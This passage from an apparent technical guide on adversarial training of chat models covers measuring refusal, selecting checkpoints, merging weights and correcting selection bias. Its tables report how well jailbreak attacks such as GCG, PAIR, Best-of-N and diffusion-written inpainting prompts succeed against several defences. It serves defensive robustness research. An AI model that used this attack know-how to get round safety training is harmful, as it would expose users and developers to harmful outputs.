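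Results for a different attack type are the hardest to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues reduced ASR on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a collection of human-written jailbreaks. They suggest that their attacker used too narrow a range of attacks. A high ASR on another attack type may therefore be a weakness the model already had, so only a rise since the earlier checkpoint is evidence that robustness fell.

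The length of the attack string also matters. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that, across models trained against GCG strings of different lengths, GCG's ASR was higher when the test strings were long relative to the training strings. With two other attacks, BEAST and GCQ, the relationship was clear for only some models. A team should therefore keep the length fixed across checkpoints, and should not expect a change in the model to affect every attack in the same way.

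### Separating blanket refusal from discrimination

A model that refuses fewer harmful requests than before may have become worse at distinguishing them from harmless ones, or it may have become less inclined to refuse anything. A set of prompts that pairs each harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one can show which has happened. For example, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer with a request for help managing the employer's money honestly.

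Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, use two standard formulas from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

$H$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $F$ is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means the model has a stronger overall tendency to refuse.

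The table compares an early checkpoint with two possible late ones.

| Checkpoint | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Late, less blanket refusal | 73% | 10% | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| Late, worse discrimination | 73% | 30% | 1.14 | −0.04 |

Both late checkpoints comply with 27% of harmful requests, up from 5%. In the middle row, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests as well as it did before. The rise in harmful compliance is still a safety problem, but going back to the early checkpoint would mean refusing 40% of harmless requests.

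The team should run the test twice, once with plain prompts and once with the same jailbreak applied to both prompts in each pair, because a model may distinguish the plain prompts well but the jailbroken ones badly.

The formulas don't work for refusal rates of 0% or 100%, where $z$ is infinite. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by adding 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. To get an uncertainty interval for the change between two checkpoints, the team can resample the requests many times, keeping both checkpoints' answers to each request together.

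The formulas also assume that the model's internal "harmfulness scores" have the same spread for harmful and harmless requests. If they don't, $d'$ can change when only the inclination to refuse has changed. A team can test for this by giving the late checkpoint a stricter system prompt, until it refuses as many harmless prompts as the early one did. If its ASR then returns to the early level, reduced over-refusal is enough to explain the rise. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts changed $c$ much more than $d'$ across 13 models, which makes them suitable for this test. Nobody appears to have tried the test on checkpoints from adversarial training.

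Training can also shift a model's general tendency to refuse. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that teaching a model to answer harmless requests it had been refusing can also make it answer harmful requests more often.

A model may answer a harmful request even when its activations still distinguish that request from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect harmful requests in the original models, then applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes worked about as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But just before the answer began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in versions that refused much less, compared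 with 87% in the others.

A successful probe therefore doesn't mean that $d'$ is unchanged. If a model always answered harmless requests and now answers most harmful ones too, its $d'$ has fallen, even if its activations still distinguish the two. The probes are also less certain to work after adversarial training, because Cao and colleagues did not test them there. Abbas and colleagues found that latent adversarial training reorganised the activations related to refusal, so a probe fitted before that training could fail even if the model still recognised harmful requests.

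### Branching experiments

To test a cause directly, the team can go back to a checkpoint from just before the rise and continue training in several branches. A control branch repeats the original settings, and each other branch differs from it by one change. All branches should start with the same weights and optimiser state and run for the same number of updates.

| Change | Cause tested | Result that supports it | Result that counts against it |
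|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the pool with full-length attacks on the same requests | Stale pool | ASR of fresh attacks stops rising | ASR rises as in the control, even though the rebuilt attacks worked at first |
| Remove the utility loss | Utility-driven drift | ASR stops rising, and d′ ends higher than in the control | ASR rises as in the control |
| Remove the utility loss | Reduced over-refusal | ASR and benign compliance both end lower than in the control, with the same d′ | ASR stays high even after benign compliance falls back to its earlier level |
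| Add new harmful requests, with fresh attacks | Overfitting | ASR on validation requests rises less than with a rebuilt pool alone | The result is no better than with a rebuilt pool alone |
| Hold the learning rate | Overfitting set off by a falling rate | The gap between training and new requests stops widening | The gap widens as in the control |

Rebuilding the pool also strengthens the safety gradients, so it could stop drift caused by the utility loss. If rebuilding the pool stops the fall in robustness and removing the utility loss does not, a stale pool is the better explanation. If both stop it, the two causes are probably acting together.

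Removing the utility loss is a clearer test than halving it, because AdamW may largely cancel the effect of a smaller utility weight once the safety gradients have faded. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ordinary data can change a model when no safety terms oppose it. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised models' ASRs from near zero to as high as 85.7%. A few safety examples restored their refusals, which suggests that the models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. These models had ordinary safety training, so an adversarially trained model might change less.

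New harmful requests need new attacks, so the branch that uses them also refreshes the attack pool. The team should therefore compare it with the rebuilt-pool branch, which has fresh attacks on the old requests, as well as with the control.

Only the learning-rate test has a close published precedent, in the image-classifier experiments by Wang, Li and colleagues described earlier. In a language model, a higher learning rate also lets the utility loss move the weights further, so if ASR rises faster when the team does not lower the rate, drift is more likely than overfitting. The test works only if the original run lowered its learning rate.

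No published study appears to have run these branches on a chat model whose robustness was falling, so how well they separate the causes is unknown. Small differences between branches will be weak evidence. If seeds vary by 5.4 points, as in the WildJailbreak results, the difference between two branches with three seeds each has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Branches from one checkpoint may vary less because they share most of their training.

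Running the full set also takes a lot of compute. For a run like R2D2's, repeating the last 200 updates takes about 51 GPU-hours, so a control and four branches with three seeds each would take about 770. Rebuilding a pool of 180 attacks adds 60 GPU-hours if each attack takes 20 minutes. Most teams should therefore use the table of predictions to pick one or two branches. For example, if fresh attacks fail on training requests but work on new ones, the team should start by adding harmful requests.

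## Rules for stopping and for choosing a checkpoint

Once a team has measured its checkpoints, it needs a rule for choosing one. It may also want a separate rule for ending the run early, since training and testing both take GPU time. If the team saves its checkpoints, stopping too late only wastes compute, because it can go back to an earlier one, but if it stops too early, it may never train the model it would have chosen.

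### An invented run

The table shows an invented run in which robustness declines late. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured with one fixed attack on 200 harmful requests, and benign compliance is measured on 250 harmless ones. The last two columns combine the two measures into a weighted score.

| Step | ASR | Benign compliance | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
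| 0 | 62% | 97% | 67.5 | 49.8 |
| 250 | 9% | 41% | 66.0 | 81.0 |
| 500 | 6% | 63% | 78.5 | 87.8 |
| 750 | 8% | 84% | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| 1000 | 11% | 90% | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| 1500 | 17% | 93% | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| 2000 | 22% | 94% | 86.0 | 81.2 |

### Choosing by one measure or none

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint, which here is step 2000. This requires no testing, so random variation in test results can't bias the choice. It suits a recipe that the team has already measured from start to finish without seeing robustness fall. In this run, the last checkpoint has an ASR of 22%, nearly four times the run's lowest.

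Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest ASR gives step 500, where attacks succeed on 6% of requests but the model refuses 37% of harmless ones. This rule suits a model that can't resist attacks by refusing, such as the translation model described earlier, and research into how far a method can lower the ASR. Akhondzadeh and colleagues in effect used it when they reported the seventh of their ten rounds.

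### Choosing by both measures

A helpfulness floor is the lowest benign compliance that the team will accept. The team discards every checkpoint below the floor and picks the remaining one with the lowest ASR. With a floor of 85%, steps 0, 1000, 1500 and 2000 remain, and step 1000 has the lowest ASR. The rule suits a product that isn't worth releasing unless it stays useful.

The floor should depend on how the original model scores on the same test. Hu and colleagues measured 66.0% compliance on XSTest for the undefended Llama 3 8B, while Dékány and colleagues measured 98.0% for the same model. A floor of 85% would have ruled out even the original model in the first setup. A team could instead set the floor 12 percentage points below the original model's score, which gives the same 85% in the invented run.

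The opposite rule sets a ceiling on ASR and takes the most helpful checkpoint below it. A ceiling of 10% leaves steps 250, 500 and 750, of which step 750 has the highest compliance. This rule suits a team with a safety requirement that it can't relax. Under either rule, there may be no checkpoint that qualifies, in which case the team has nothing to release yet.

A weighted score allows a loss on one measure to make up for a gain on the other:

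$$\text{score} = w\,(100\% - \text{ASR}) + (1-w)\,\text{compliance}$$

Here $w$ is the weight on robustness. Equal weights select step 1000, while weights of 0.8 on robustness and 0.2 on compliance select step 750. Step 1000 has 3 points more ASR and 6 points more compliance than step 750, so it scores higher when one point of ASR counts for less than two points of compliance, which is when $w$ is below 2/3.

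One way to set $w$ is to estimate how bad each kind of failure is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and the team considers a harmful answer 2,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A one-point rise in ASR is then about as bad as a two-point drop in compliance, so $w$ is about 2/3 and steps 750 and 1000 score the same. Few teams could estimate either number to within a factor of two, so the score is less precise than it looks. It can also hide a serious failure. With equal weights, the undefended model scores better than step 250, even though attacks on it succeed 62% of the time. A weighted score is most useful for sorting many checkpoints automatically, after a floor on compliance and a ceiling on ASR have removed the unacceptable ones.

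A checkpoint is on the Pareto front unless another checkpoint is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. In this run only step 250 is off the front, because steps 500 and 750 both have a lower ASR and higher compliance. The front therefore leaves six of the seven candidates to choose from. It is still worth plotting when the people who will set the floor want to see how much robustness they would give up for each level of helpfulness.

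### Early stopping with patience

Early stopping ends the run when the score stops improving. The team chooses a number of measurements, called the patience, and stops training when that many in a row fail to beat the best score so far. It then goes back to the checkpoint with the best score.

Suppose the team uses a patience of two and tracks only attack success rate (ASR), so training stops after two evaluations in a row without a new low. ASR is 6% at step 500 and no lower at steps 750 and 1000, so the run stops at step 1000 and the team goes back to the step 500 checkpoint. This saves half the training time, but the chosen model refuses more than a third of harmless requests.

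Adding helpfulness to the score can make the result worse if the patience is too short. On the equal-weight score, step 250 is slightly worse than the original, undefended model, so a patience of one ends the run there and returns the original model. A patience of two lets the run continue past step 250 and eventually returns step 1000.

A floor causes a similar problem. Steps 250, 500 and 750 are all below the 85% floor, so a patience of three would end the run at step 750, when only the original model is eligible. The team can avoid this by starting the count only after a trained checkpoint has reached the floor. Step 1000 then becomes the best checkpoint so far. Steps 1500 and 2000 don't improve on it, so a patience of two ends the run and selects step 1000.

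Early stopping worked well for image classifiers, which can't lower their robust error by refusing. If a chat model refuses too much early in training, early stopping suits long runs where the team already knows roughly how long helpfulness takes to recover. In a short run, it is usually safer to finish training and then choose a checkpoint.

### Near-ties

Some of these choices depend on differences that the tests are too small to detect. Step 750 misses the 85% floor by one point, but its 84% compliance, measured on 250 prompts, has a standard error of 2.3 points. A checkpoint with a true compliance of exactly 85% would score 84% or lower about 36% of the time. Step 1000 more clearly meets the floor, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 93%.

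An ASR of 8% isn't clearly better than one of 11% either. If the errors at the two steps were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Comparing results prompt by prompt helps less than usual here because so few attacks succeed, 16 at step 750 and 22 at step 1000. If 12 requests succeed at both steps, then 4 succeed only at step 750 and 10 only at step 1000. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The difference would be clear only if all 16 requests that succeeded at step 750 also succeeded at step 1000. With independent errors, a 3-point gap would need about 760 prompts per checkpoint to be twice its standard error.

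Rerunning an attack can change the result even more than changing the prompts does. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same Zephyr model trained with CAT, each time on 40 requests, and it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of them. Its success rate against their own MixAT model varied much less, at 0%, 2.5% and 2.5%. They conclude that randomness matters most for models of intermediate robustness.

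A team could handle near-ties as follows:

1. Keep every checkpoint that isn't clearly below the floor.
2. Find the lowest ASR among them.
3. Treat another checkpoint as tied with it if its ASR is at most 3 points higher and the difference isn't clear on the same prompts.
4. Choose the tied checkpoint with the highest benign compliance.
5. If compliance is also too close to call, rerun the attack with new seeds on both and pool the results.

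In the invented run, step 750 passes the first stage and has the lowest ASR. Step 1000's ASR is 3 points higher, which is close enough to count as a tie, and its compliance is 6 points higher, so the team chooses step 1000. The gain in compliance is about twice its standard error, so it is better supported than the increase in ASR. But the true increase in ASR could be as large as 9 points, and a team that can't accept that should test both checkpoints on more prompts.

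Without the limit of 3 points, a test that is too small would favour helpfulness. With only 40 harmful requests, even rates of 8% and 22% differ by less than two standard errors, so the team would treat steps 750 and 2000 as tied and choose step 2000, missing the loss of robustness.

If the selected checkpoint may be just below the floor, the easiest remedy is to test it on more harmless prompts, which don't require running an attack. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of an 84% rate falls from 2.3 points to 1.2.

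A stricter policy requires the whole uncertainty interval to satisfy the limit. Under a 10% ceiling, that would rule out step 750, whose interval runs from about 5% to 13%, and narrowly rule out step 500, whose interval ends at 10.2%. A team that wants this much certainty has to plan for more than 200 prompts.

### Fixing the rule before training

A team that sets its limits after seeing the results can justify almost any checkpoint. In the invented run, every checkpoint except step 250 has the best weighted score for some value of $w$:

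| Weight on robustness | Step with the best score |
|---|---|
| Below 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.07 to 0.17 | 2000 |
| 0.17 to 0.33 | 1500 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 1000 |
| 0.67 to 0.91 | 750 |
| Above 0.91 | 500 |

Limits are just as flexible. Raising the ASR ceiling from 10% to 15%, 20% or 25% moves the choice from step 750 to step 1000, 1500 or 2000, respectively. Even an honest team that has just seen 84% compliance can easily persuade itself that 80% was always a reasonable floor.

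The choice of attacks matters for the same reason. If one of four attacks works unusually well on the checkpoint the team prefers, the team will more easily find reasons to drop that attack. Before training starts, the team should therefore write down the attacks and their settings, the prompts, the judge, the floor or weights, the tie rule and the measurement schedule.

A team that has committed to a rule should still correct mistakes. If the judge turns out to miss refusals with curly apostrophes, the team should correct it, rescore every checkpoint, record the date and reason for the change, and report what the original rule would have chosen. Committing to a rule doesn't remove the bias that comes from choosing the best of several noisy scores, so the chosen checkpoint still needs a separate test.

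### What developers do

Developers rarely publish an exact rule, but *Fool's Gold* contains one. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft wrote it down before taking the measurements it governs, and dated any later amendments. The score to maximise for this decoy defence is the share of answers under attack that a judge considers fatally flawed. Training continued for another round only if this share had risen by more than 0.01 on the validation prompts and at least 100 usable harmful answers remained to train against. The limit was eight rounds. If a round raised the measure of benign refusals by more than 0.10, the run ended and that round's checkpoint was ineligible. Russinovich then chose the eligible checkpoint with the highest share of fatally flawed answers.

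This rule combines a helpfulness limit with a patience of one. Seven of the eight models met the criteria for effectiveness and usefulness, although for two of them the uncertainty interval for benign refusals extended past the limit. The required gain of 0.01 is small compared with the noise. For the largest model, the interval around a share of 0.654 runs from 0.585 to 0.718, so whether a round counts as an improvement could easily depend on chance.

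The rule would also work badly on a model that refuses too much early in training and recovers later. In the invented run, compliance has fallen by 56 points at step 250, so the rule would end training there, with only the original model eligible. For such a run, checkpoints that exceed the limit should be excluded from the final choice, but training should continue.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) stopped training when their attack no longer succeeded, which happened after two rounds. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. The researchers trained an attacker to write answers that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored poorly. In each round, they added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model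 from scratch. Language models could train on the resulting reward models for three times as many steps as usual before exploiting errors in the scores.

Training from scratch on all the attacks found so far makes a new model less likely to forget an old attack. But the stopping rule depends on one attack, which may fail because the attacker is too weak. The rule would also be risky for a chat model that refuses too much early on. If a team counted an attack as failed once its ASR fell below 10%, the invented run would end at step 250, the only checkpoint off the Pareto front, with an ASR of 9% and compliance of 41%.

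Hu and colleagues used proxy scores that take little compute to decide which models to test with the full set of attacks. They describe the scores as similar to those in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, which suggests using such scores to find the most robust checkpoint in a run. They don't give a formula or a threshold, so another team could not repeat the selection exactly. In one experiment, they compared two models at equal compliance, which serves the same purpose as a floor. Training on the most effective of their generated prompts gave a robustness of 78%, compared with 39% for the least effective.

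A team can also fix the checkpoint at a set amount of training data. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two Llama models on stored jailbreaks, starting with the prompts that had worked most often. They saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts and reported the one reached after the hardest half of the pool. The models had little left to learn from the easier half, where 76% of the prompts had worked against the 8B model in at most 3 of 64 tries. A cutoff like this can't favour a checkpoint whose ASR was low by chance. But it also doesn't take over-refusal into account, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the cutoff after looking at how difficult the prompts were.

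### Averaging and interpolating checkpoints

A team doesn't have to use one of its saved checkpoints as it is. It can also mix the weights of two models. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights, the mixture is

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. As with a scaled adapter, each mixture needs its own tests but no further training.

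The scores of a half-and-half mixture of two checkpoints don't have to fall halfway between theirs. If they did in the invented run, a mixture of steps 500 and 2000 would have an ASR of 14% and a compliance of 78.5%, which is worse on both measures than either step 750 or step 1000. Interpolation helps only if the mixture keeps more of one checkpoint's robustness, or more of the other's helpfulness, than a simple average would.

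Most of the evidence from language models comes from mixing a defended model with the original one. Dékány and colleagues did this by scaling a LoRA adapter by $\lambda$. For MixAT, values between 0.5 and 1.0 gave good robustness with little loss of utility. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, did the same for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to resist prompt injection. As they moved from the original weights to the defended ones, average ASR fell steadily, while average utility fell by less than about one percentage point. But they weighted the averages by the number of examples in each benchmark, so a large loss on a small test of agent tasks would barely have changed average utility.

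*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a floor rule for choosing $\lambda$, the share of the adversarially trained model when it is mixed with its original. The researchers took the largest share, up to one half, that kept accuracy on CommonsenseQA within 0.05 of the original's. This gave shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for three models. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and can miss refusals in chat, so a floor on compliance with benign requests would be safer.

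Mixing can also restore safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), researchers fine-tuned safety-trained models on a new task, then interpolated back towards the original weights. This reduced the loss of safety and kept the performance on the task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that mixing in between 10% and 40% of a safety-trained model was generally enough for the best trade-off between refusing harmful requests and solving maths problems. If the utility loss has reduced robustness during a run, mixing a little of an earlier, more robust checkpoint into a late one might restore some of it. But these studies tested safety lost in ordinary fine-tuning, in models without adversarial training.

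The result depends on which models go into the mixture. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixed chat models with the base models they were made from. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, fell to about the base model's level. Knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed, so the mixtures became less safe but gained little new ability to cause harm.

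Averaging several checkpoints from one run has less evidence behind it. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) tested this on a preference-training run, weighting each checkpoint based on its loss or step number. The best average scored 0.99% higher than the final checkpoint on a combination of ToxiGen and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers. The researchers picked that average from many by its score on the same tests, and they did not attack the models, so the result is weak evidence about robustness. In image classifiers, an average of late checkpoints declined along with them. A team that tries averaging should therefore use checkpoints from around the best one and leave out the end of a declining run.

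A LoRA adapter stores its change to the weights as a product of two small matrices. Averaging these matrices separately across two adapters gives a different result from averaging the products, so the team should multiply out each adapter first and then average the full changes.

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich also considered interpolated checkpoints, and tested them with new attacks and a larger set of harmless prompts before choosing. Other teams should do the same. Every extra value of $\lambda$ adds a candidate that could score best by chance, so it makes sense to choose three or four values beforehand.

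### When to change the run

A run may produce no good checkpoint, and then no selection rule can help. For example, if the team needs an ASR below 5%, every checkpoint in the invented run fails, including those that refuse most. In that case, the team should look for the cause and train again.

A near miss needs a smaller response. With a floor of 85% and a ceiling of 10%, no checkpoint qualifies, but step 750 misses the floor by one percentage point and step 1000 misses the ceiling by one. The team could test both checkpoints on more prompts, or go back to step 750 and repeat the next 250 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. If the best checkpoint is the last one, the run may have been too short.

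Three changes to training data show how much a new run can achieve. Gupta and colleagues added one harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak for every harmful prompt. Chen and colleagues had put every simulated injection at the end of a document, which taught the model to ignore the last instruction even when it came from the user, so they moved about half of the injections to the beginning. Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16.

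| Change | Measure of attack success | Before | After | Measure of helpfulness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | WildJailbreak ASR | 2.1% | 5.1% | Compliance with jailbreak-like harmless prompts | 16.2% | 51.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo ASR | 0% | 1.9% | AgentDojo tasks completed | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | ASR of generated prompts | 54% | 22% | XSTest compliance | About 40% | About 40% |

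Hu and colleagues report the clearest improvement, because the ASR fell by more than half while compliance stayed level. Chen and colleagues gave up a little robustness for a gain of 69 points in completed tasks. An earlier checkpoint would probably not have helped them much, since the flaw was in the data from the start. The case for Gupta and colleagues' change is weaker. Their mixed training had the higher ASR, so neither model is better on both measures, although they describe the mixed training as strictly better. An earlier checkpoint from the original run might have offered a similar trade-off, but they report only one checkpoint per run.

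A team that has trained on stored attacks could also try generating new ones during training. Dékány and colleagues compared the usual version of MixAT, which does this, with a version trained on stored attacks built against the original model. On Llama 3 8B, at least one attack succeeded on 55% of requests after training on stored attacks and 25% after training on new ones. Some of that gain came from refusing more, because XSTest compliance was 56% with stored attacks and 40% with new ones. On Zephyr, compliance was almost the same in both versions, and the attack success rate was 25% with stored attacks and 15% with new ones, a difference of only 4 requests out of 40.

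A team whose robust checkpoint refuses too much may gain more from repeating the run once or twice with a new random seed than from comparing neighbouring checkpoints more closely. Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the seed. In each run, at least one attack succeeded on 12.5% of requests, but XSTest compliance was 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4%. That range of almost 26 points is larger than the gap between steps 500 and 750 in the invented run.

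## Testing the chosen checkpoint on new prompts and attacks

The chosen checkpoint's attack success rate (ASR) on the validation prompts probably underestimates its ASR on new prompts, because the team picked the checkpoint partly for its low validation ASR. The validation ASR also covers only the attacks that the team used for validation. The final test therefore needs new prompts and at least one new kind of attack.

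### Why the winning score is too good

The best of several measured scores usually belongs to a model that was both good and lucky. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, calculate how much of the winner's score is luck. Suppose $K$ checkpoints all have the same true ASR, $p$, and the team measures each on $n$ prompts. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal curve, the lowest measured ASR averages

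$$p - g_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $g_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard normal curve, which is 1.54 for ten draws. In the earlier example of ten checkpoints with a true ASR of 10%, each measured on 100 prompts, the standard error is 3 points, so the lowest score averages 10 − (1.54 × 3) = 5.4%. (An exact calculation, without the normal curve, gives 5.65%.)

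The table shows the average lowest score when every checkpoint has a true ASR of 10%.

| Checkpoints compared | 100 prompts | 400 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 7.7% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Using four times as many prompts halves the bias, while going from ten checkpoints to twenty adds only about a point to it. According to *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023), the bias is also likely to compound over a sequence of choices, such as picking a training seed, then a checkpoint, then a mixture of weights.

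Selection bias can also make robustness appear to fall late in training. In the ten-checkpoint example, the last checkpoint averages 10% and the lowest of the ten scores averages 5.4%. The run seems to have lost 4.6 points of robustness, even though its robustness did not change.

These figures assume that the checkpoints are equally robust. If one is more robust than the others, luck has less influence on which one wins. De la Pena and colleagues prove that the winner's average score exceeds the best model's true performance by the largest margin when all the models perform equally well.

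### Shared prompts and similar weights

Teams normally test every checkpoint on the same prompts, so the errors in their scores are not independent, and an error that all the checkpoints share doesn't affect which one scores lowest. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the bias is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the average lowest score from 5.4% to 6.7%, and a correlation of 0.9 raises it to 8.5%.

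Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared the mistakes of 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the selection bias by more than a third. These classifiers had many different designs, so checkpoints from a single run, whose weights are similar, probably agree even more often.

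Running a new GCG or PAIR search at each checkpoint makes the checkpoints harder to compare, because the attack's randomness adds errors they don't share. Even with shared prompts, the published ASR is uncertain, because an easy or hard set of prompts can shift every checkpoint's ASR by several points.

Reusing a test set has done little damage in image classification. Mania and colleagues note that when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, most models scored lower, but the models that did better on the old sets still did better on the new ones. However, the ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so this is weak reassurance for a team testing on 100 harmful requests.

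### What a fresh test set fixes

A measurement on new prompts can't have influenced the choice of checkpoint, so its errors are as likely to make the checkpoint look worse as better. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a test for approving model updates, likewise says that a validation score is unbiased for a single model fixed in advance, but not for the one that scores best among many. In the example, the chosen checkpoint would average 10% on the new prompts, with a standard error of 1.5 points if there were 400 of them.

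If the team dislikes the test result and picks another checkpoint, the test set has become a second validation set, and the team needs new prompts for the score it publishes. Test prompts also have to be new in substance, because a test request that only rewords a training request would cause data leakage, which *BRIDGE* lists as another source of inflated scores.

Before testing the chosen checkpoint, the team should plan to run the same test on the last checkpoint and the original model. Comparing the results shows whether choosing an earlier checkpoint helped.

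Some statistical methods correct the winning checkpoint's score without new prompts. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents one that allows any dependence between the candidates, so it suits checkpoints tested on the same prompts. Nested cross-validation repeatedly splits the data, choosing a model on one part and testing it on another, but it estimates how well the selection procedure works rather than how good the released model is. Methods like these can't account for an attack that the team never tried.

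### How the choice of attack can reverse a verdict

The clearest example is distributional adversarial training (DAT), which Hu and colleagues published in February 2026. They argue that earlier methods train on too narrow a range of prompts. A model may refuse a carefully optimised attack but answer the same request written in the past tense or in another language.

DAT widens the range in four steps:

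1. The researchers take the harmful behaviours in HarmBench's training split, each with the opening of an answer that complies.
2. A diffusion language model, LLaDA 8B, writes 1,000 prompts to fit each answer. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that comes before an answer.
3. The researchers try these prompts on the model they want to defend and keep the 16 most effective for each behaviour, or 1,600 in all.
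4. They train the model on these prompts for six epochs, adding a new continuous attack to each prompt and using a KL term to preserve helpfulness.

They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. The StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. Besides GCG and PAIR, they used three attacks that make about 1,000 attempts. Direct repeatedly sends the plain request. Best-of-N sends randomly scrambled versions of it. Inpainting uses prompts written by a diffusion model, as in DAT's training data. The "any attack" column counts a request if at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

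| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
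| Llama 3 8B, diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, none | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The Llama model trained with CAT is slightly more robust to GCG than the one trained with DAT, but much less robust to Inpainting, which has an ASR of 88% against the CAT model and 32% against the DAT model. The model trained on diffusion prompts without continuous attacks resists Inpainting better than any other model in the Llama comparison, but Best-of-N succeeds against it on 88% of requests.

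However, the comparison is biased in DAT's favour, because inpainting was a new kind of attack for CAT but had been used to produce DAT's training prompts. Against the four attacks absent from both models' training, DAT has no clear advantage on Llama 3 8B.

Over-refusal does not explain DAT's lead on Llama, because the CAT and DAT models have the same XSTest compliance. On Qwen, DAT's compliance is 8 points lower, which may explain only a little of the 75-point difference in ASR. However, both DAT models refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

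Inpainting was also the attack used when Hu and colleagues lowered ASR from 54% to 22%, as described earlier, by training Llama 3 8B on 16 generated prompts per behaviour instead of 1. But training on one highly effective prompt per behaviour produced a more robust model than training on 16 ineffective ones. In the main comparison, a model trained on 16 prompts had a higher ASR of 32%, but it also answered more of the XSTest prompts.

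They support the approach with a theorem:

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{diffusion}}| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{real}}$ is the model's average loss under attack on the prompts that would naturally precede harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diffusion}}$ is the same average on the diffusion model's prompts. $M$ is the largest magnitude the loss can have. The distance $\varepsilon$ is 0 if the two kinds of prompt have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the two averages differ by at most a tenth of $M$. The experiments are better evidence for DAT than the theorem, because the researchers do not estimate $\varepsilon$, and because the theorem requires a bounded loss and the away loss is unbounded without cut-offs.

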